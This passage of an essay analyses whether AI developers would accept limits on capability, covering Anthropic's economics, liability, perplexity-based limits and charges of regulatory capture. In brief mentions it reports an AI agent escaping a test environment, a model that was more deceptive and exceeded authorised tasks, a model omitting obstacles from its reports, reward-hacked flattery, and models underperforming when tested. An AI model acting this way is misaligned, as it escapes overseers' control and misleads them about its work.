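Anthropic could recover some of its stranded costs by reselling computing capacity, which was so scarce in 2026 that short-term capacity cost far more than long-term capacity. But the most eager buyers would be other developers, who would use it to train and run general-purpose models. Anthropic would leave the business but sell others the means to continue it, as GM did when it sold its share of Ethyl.

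The calculation leaves out the value of general-purpose models to the company that builds them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals otherwise. A developer could keep a general-purpose model for its own use and sell only narrow ones, but it would still have built the product that worries people.

It also assumes that a company must replace all of its lost profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors could therefore more easily defend giving up some profit on legal grounds, but the company would still have to pay for $69.8 billion of computing.

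### How liability, regulated buyers or a cap could change demand

The break-even figures apply to a developer that withdraws while its rivals carry on, which is the least favourable setting for any substitute. CFC substitutes would have failed a similar test in 1985, when no rule kept the cheaper CFCs off the market. Narrow and verified systems could become much more valuable if the rules changed.

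Liability could raise the cost of continuing with general-purpose models. If Anthropic could replace $4 billion of the $28.4 billion it would lose by withdrawing, it would withdraw if it expected the models to cost it more than $24.4 billion a year in damages. A one-in-ten chance each year of owing more than $244 billion would be enough. The company warns in its prospectus that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, and most of its worth is the profit they expect from general-purpose models, which they would also lose if it withdrew. The threat of ruin is therefore a weak reason to withdraw.

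Liability is more likely to work on particular uses. A hospital that could be sued over a wrong diagnosis may prefer a system with test results for that diagnosis to a general-purpose model not tested for it. Developers might then withdraw from a few risky markets and keep selling general-purpose models everywhere else. In the markets they left, a narrow product could replace most of what they lost. They can also charge vetted customers for restricted access to a risky model, which gives them less reason to withdraw it.

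Regulated buyers already pay for narrow and verified systems. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans and other images. Before line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998, engineers proved mathematically that safety-critical software for its driverless trains met the specification. In both settings a regulator asks for evidence about a defined task, and a system that does only that task is easier to test. If governments demanded similar evidence before anyone used AI in banking, power grids or public services, the market for narrow and verified systems would grow.

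General-purpose models could still take much of that business. A developer can freeze one version of a model, restrict it to a single task and submit it for approval like any other device. Plenty of work in regulated industries also needs no approval. Sacra lists healthcare uses for Claude such as appealing rejected insurance claims, where a mistake wastes time and money but does not directly injure a patient.

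A cap on training compute would help most because it would also bind rivals. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a rule that would bar anyone outside the consortium from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. A developer that turned to narrow systems would then not lose its customers to a more capable competitor. The prospect of a cap might also attract investment in verified systems years in advance, as the prospect of limits on CFCs did for their substitutes.

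Whether customers would then choose narrow systems depends on where the cap is set. If it only blocked models more capable than today's, customers would keep buying today's general-purpose models, which already do a great deal. Narrow systems would gain mainly in fields where they could exceed the cap, such as drug design. To shift most demand to narrow systems, governments would have to take existing products off the market, and hundreds of thousands of businesses would object. Hausenloy and colleagues add that a limit on computing power would have to fall over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same amount.

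The rule would also need supporters. LawZero fits the role of the Baptist in Yandle's terms, since it can explain why a limit on agents would serve the public and has no rival agent to sell. The bootlegger would be a company that sold only narrow or verified systems and stood to gain billions if general-purpose models left the market. Alphabet and Microsoft, the largest companies with narrow systems, also sell general-purpose models and would lose more from the rule than they gained. Smaller specialists have a clearer interest in it, unless their products work best as tools for another company's general-purpose model.

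## Proposals by AI developers in 2026 to limit capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic were the developers that asked for limits on AI in 2026. Both sell leading general-purpose models, and neither has a narrow or verified substitute to promote. But Anthropic had withdrawn a promise of restraint at the start of the year.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while competitors carried on. The company also argued that if it did so, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Time, Anthropic still planned to delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

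Philip Morris International gave much the same reason for continuing to sell cigarettes. The argument is somewhat better for an AI developer that really is more careful than its rivals, because its exit would leave the technology to less careful developers. In September Anthropic also asked for a limit that would bind its rivals.

### The calls to slow down and OpenAI's shelved model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, shortly after one of the company's researchers resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. He argued that developers should make their models more capable at a slower rate (Amodei, 2026). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps Amodei proposed. Developers would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to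 the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also said development should slow. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The other two steps depended on competitors and governments, and President Trump opposed a slowdown.

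OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

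In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The company said the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. It also said that in two tests the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work.

OpenAI showed restraint when it shelved GPT-6.1, because no rule bound its competitors, and Anthropic released a new leading model before OpenAI had a replacement. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and the wait was short. The episode suggests that a developer can reject one unsafe model and bear the loss when it expects a better one soon. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a lasting limit on what it sells.

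### The November proposals

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), asked developers to adopt a shared measure of progress and agree on limits based on it. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

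Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

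The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei supported blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Like the old promises by DuPont and Philip Morris, this promise to stop leaves the company to judge the evidence.

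### How perplexity works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a passage continues with three tokens, and the model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4. The model therefore did as well as if it had given every token a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

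perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of 0.69.

OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, a probability of roughly 50%, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code (KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026), so the percentages would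 differ for novels or news.

Unlike a cap on computing power, a perplexity limit would also catch a model that was stronger because of better pretraining methods.

Comparing companies is harder, because each divides text into tokens differently. A model that treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39 on that word. Another model might split the word into two tokens and give each a probability of 1/2, so the whole word has the same probability but the loss per token is only 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem.

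### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column adds a hypothetical rule against any loss below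 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Under the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Forbidden |

The rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

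These examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A limit on loss would therefore probably restrict developers more now than it would have in 2024.

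In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would escape a limit on perplexity. Outsiders can measure the perplexity of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (52%, with a margin of 35% to 75%). If the same held for OpenAI and Anthropic, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would slow progress that much, because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit left out.

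Kaplan also objected that developers, who normally try to make a model look better on a test, could game the measure by making it look worse. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for defensible technical reasons and got a worse score.

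The reinforcement learning objection concerns safety. If developers are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will try to get more from reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn high scores in unwanted ways, such as GPT-4o's flattery. A limit on pretraining might therefore produce models that are less capable than they would otherwise have been but harder to trust.

Kaplan would prefer to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures would cover much more of the risk, although developers could game a capability score too, by training a model to underperform when it recognises a test.

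The two companies disagree less than the headlines implied. Kaplan's objections are strong ones against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had named the omission of later training as a weakness. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's worries but still support even a simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow progress somewhat and could be improved later.

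### Which developer each yardstick would favour

A company might choose a measure because it would restrict competitors more than itself, as Salop and Scheffman describe in their account of raising rivals' costs. Davidmanheim's point about tokens shows how a measure could have that effect by accident. The other entries in this table are inferred from published figures, since neither company has said who would gain.

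| Yardstick | Probable advantage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | OpenAI | Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit |
| Loss on a shared text | The developer with the best reinforcement learning | It could keep improving without crossing the limit |
| Capability score after all training | Whoever is behind | The leader reaches the limit first |
| Computing power used in training | The most efficient developer, perhaps Anthropic | Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations |
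| How much AI speeds up AI research | Developers that automate less | Anthropic's plans depend heavily on using AI to improve AI |

Anthropic does not seem especially self-serving here. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among released models, so a limit on capability scores might have constrained Anthropic before any other developer. Kaplan did not ask for a limit on computing power, which would probably have suited Anthropic better.

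It is harder to judge how a perplexity limit would affect OpenAI. The company had greatly improved its models without lowering their loss, which suggests it could do well under such a limit. But its recent progress in pretraining has been fast, and a strict limit would stop it from using that advantage. The level of the limit, for which neither company has proposed a number, probably matters more than the choice of measure. A limit just above the best existing models would protect the leaders' position, while one below them would take away products they already sell.

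### What would be left to sell

DuPont backed a worldwide limit on CFCs in 1986, when its main replacements were still about five years from sale. OpenAI and Anthropic are likewise asking for a limit on everyone before they have a safer product. OpenAI wants its rivals to follow the same rules, as DuPont did after the American aerosol ban, so that careful developers do not fall behind.

A limit on CFCs restricted quantity, which made the remaining supply scarce and created demand for expensive replacements. The AI proposals would instead restrict how capable a model may be, without limiting how many companies could sell models at that level or how many customers they could serve. Each developer would be left selling its own general-purpose model below the limit, which rivals could gradually match.

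The price of such a model could fall quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that rate, work that costs $1 today would cost about 28 cents in six months and 8 cents in a year. If competition pushed prices down as fast as costs, a developer would need to sell 13 times as much of the same work after a year to keep its revenue steady. DuPont, by contrast, expected its substitutes to sell for several times the price of CFCs.

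Developers now escape this pressure by releasing better models and charging more for them. A limit would prevent that while it lasted, and competitors would have time to catch up. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only some months behind. Once those models reached the limit, customers could get similar capability for little more than the cost of computing. If their makers ignored the limit, they could eventually sell better models than the developers who observed it.

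This puts an AI developer in roughly the same position as the hypothetical firm that opposed a ban because rivals could copy its substitute.

The comparison may be too pessimistic. Epoch's figure comes from years of rapid progress, and some of the methods that made AI cheaper also made it more capable, so costs might fall more slowly under a limit. Developers would also save money if none of them had to train ever larger models to keep up. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can safely stop doing so alone, so both have a financial reason to want a shared limit even without a profitable substitute. How much they would save is unclear, given Anthropic's existing contracts for computing.

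A limit would also give developers a growing reason to want it repealed. Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", in which researchers keep finding better training methods that developers may not yet use. The more of these methods a company held in reserve, the further it could leap ahead once the limit ended. DuPont, by contrast, had a reason to want the limits on CFCs kept once it had built plants for HFC-134a. To reduce the overhang, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods, but outsiders would find that much harder to check than a finished model's score.

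### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics had accused Anthropic of seeking rules for its own benefit well before it asked for a slowdown. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", where regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of what AI might become. Sacks argued that the company was encouraging state laws that hurt start-ups.

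Amodei replied later that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He said the company preferred a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws. He added that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about small start-ups, but a weaker one for companies growing towards the threshold, and it does not apply to everything Anthropic has proposed since. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million, so they would be a lighter burden for Anthropic than for a new competitor. A limit on capability could also prevent a challenger from overtaking the leaders with a better model.

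*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written after Amodei's September essay, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. Other critics think Anthropic restrains itself too little. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called it "not a safe AI company", citing its race to build self-improving AI and its decision to drop the pause commitments.

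Anthropic could be sincerely worried and also stand to gain. Oye and Maxwell would regard a financial interest as useful because it would make the company defend the rule more reliably. The danger is that the same interest would shape the rule's details, as when Chemours supported limits on HFCs but resisted competition from cheaper natural refrigerants.

### Evidence that would separate self-interest from concern

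A company might support a limit that falls mainly on its competitors for either safety or commercial reasons. Its support would be better evidence of its motive if the limit restricted it more than its rivals. For example, OpenAI could accept a perplexity limit that its next model would break, or Anthropic could accept a capability limit below the level of its best model. So far, each has endorsed limits in principle without naming a level, which restricts neither company.

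A change in the rankings would provide another test. If the companies are acting out of self-interest, each one's support for limits should rise and fall with its position. Anthropic called for a slowdown when it was ahead, and a leader has an obvious reason to hold everyone in place. If it fell behind and still supported the same limit, concern about safety would become a much better explanation. The same test would apply to OpenAI if it regained the lead.

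The companies' unilateral actions are some evidence of concern, and the more a company gave up, the stronger the evidence. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress, though it also advertised that progress to investors. Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI some sales. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up by its delay. The company announced it three weeks after releasing a new leading model and 11 days after its stock market debut, when it had less immediate need for another model. It could also use the computing power for other work. A delay that lasted while a competitor took its customers would be much stronger evidence of its priorities.

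Internal company records would be better evidence than any of this. Much of what is known about why Monsanto kept selling PCBs and DuPont kept using PFOA comes from such records. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide similar evidence while the decisions still matter, if the companies show them commercial plans as well as safety tests and let them publish what they find.
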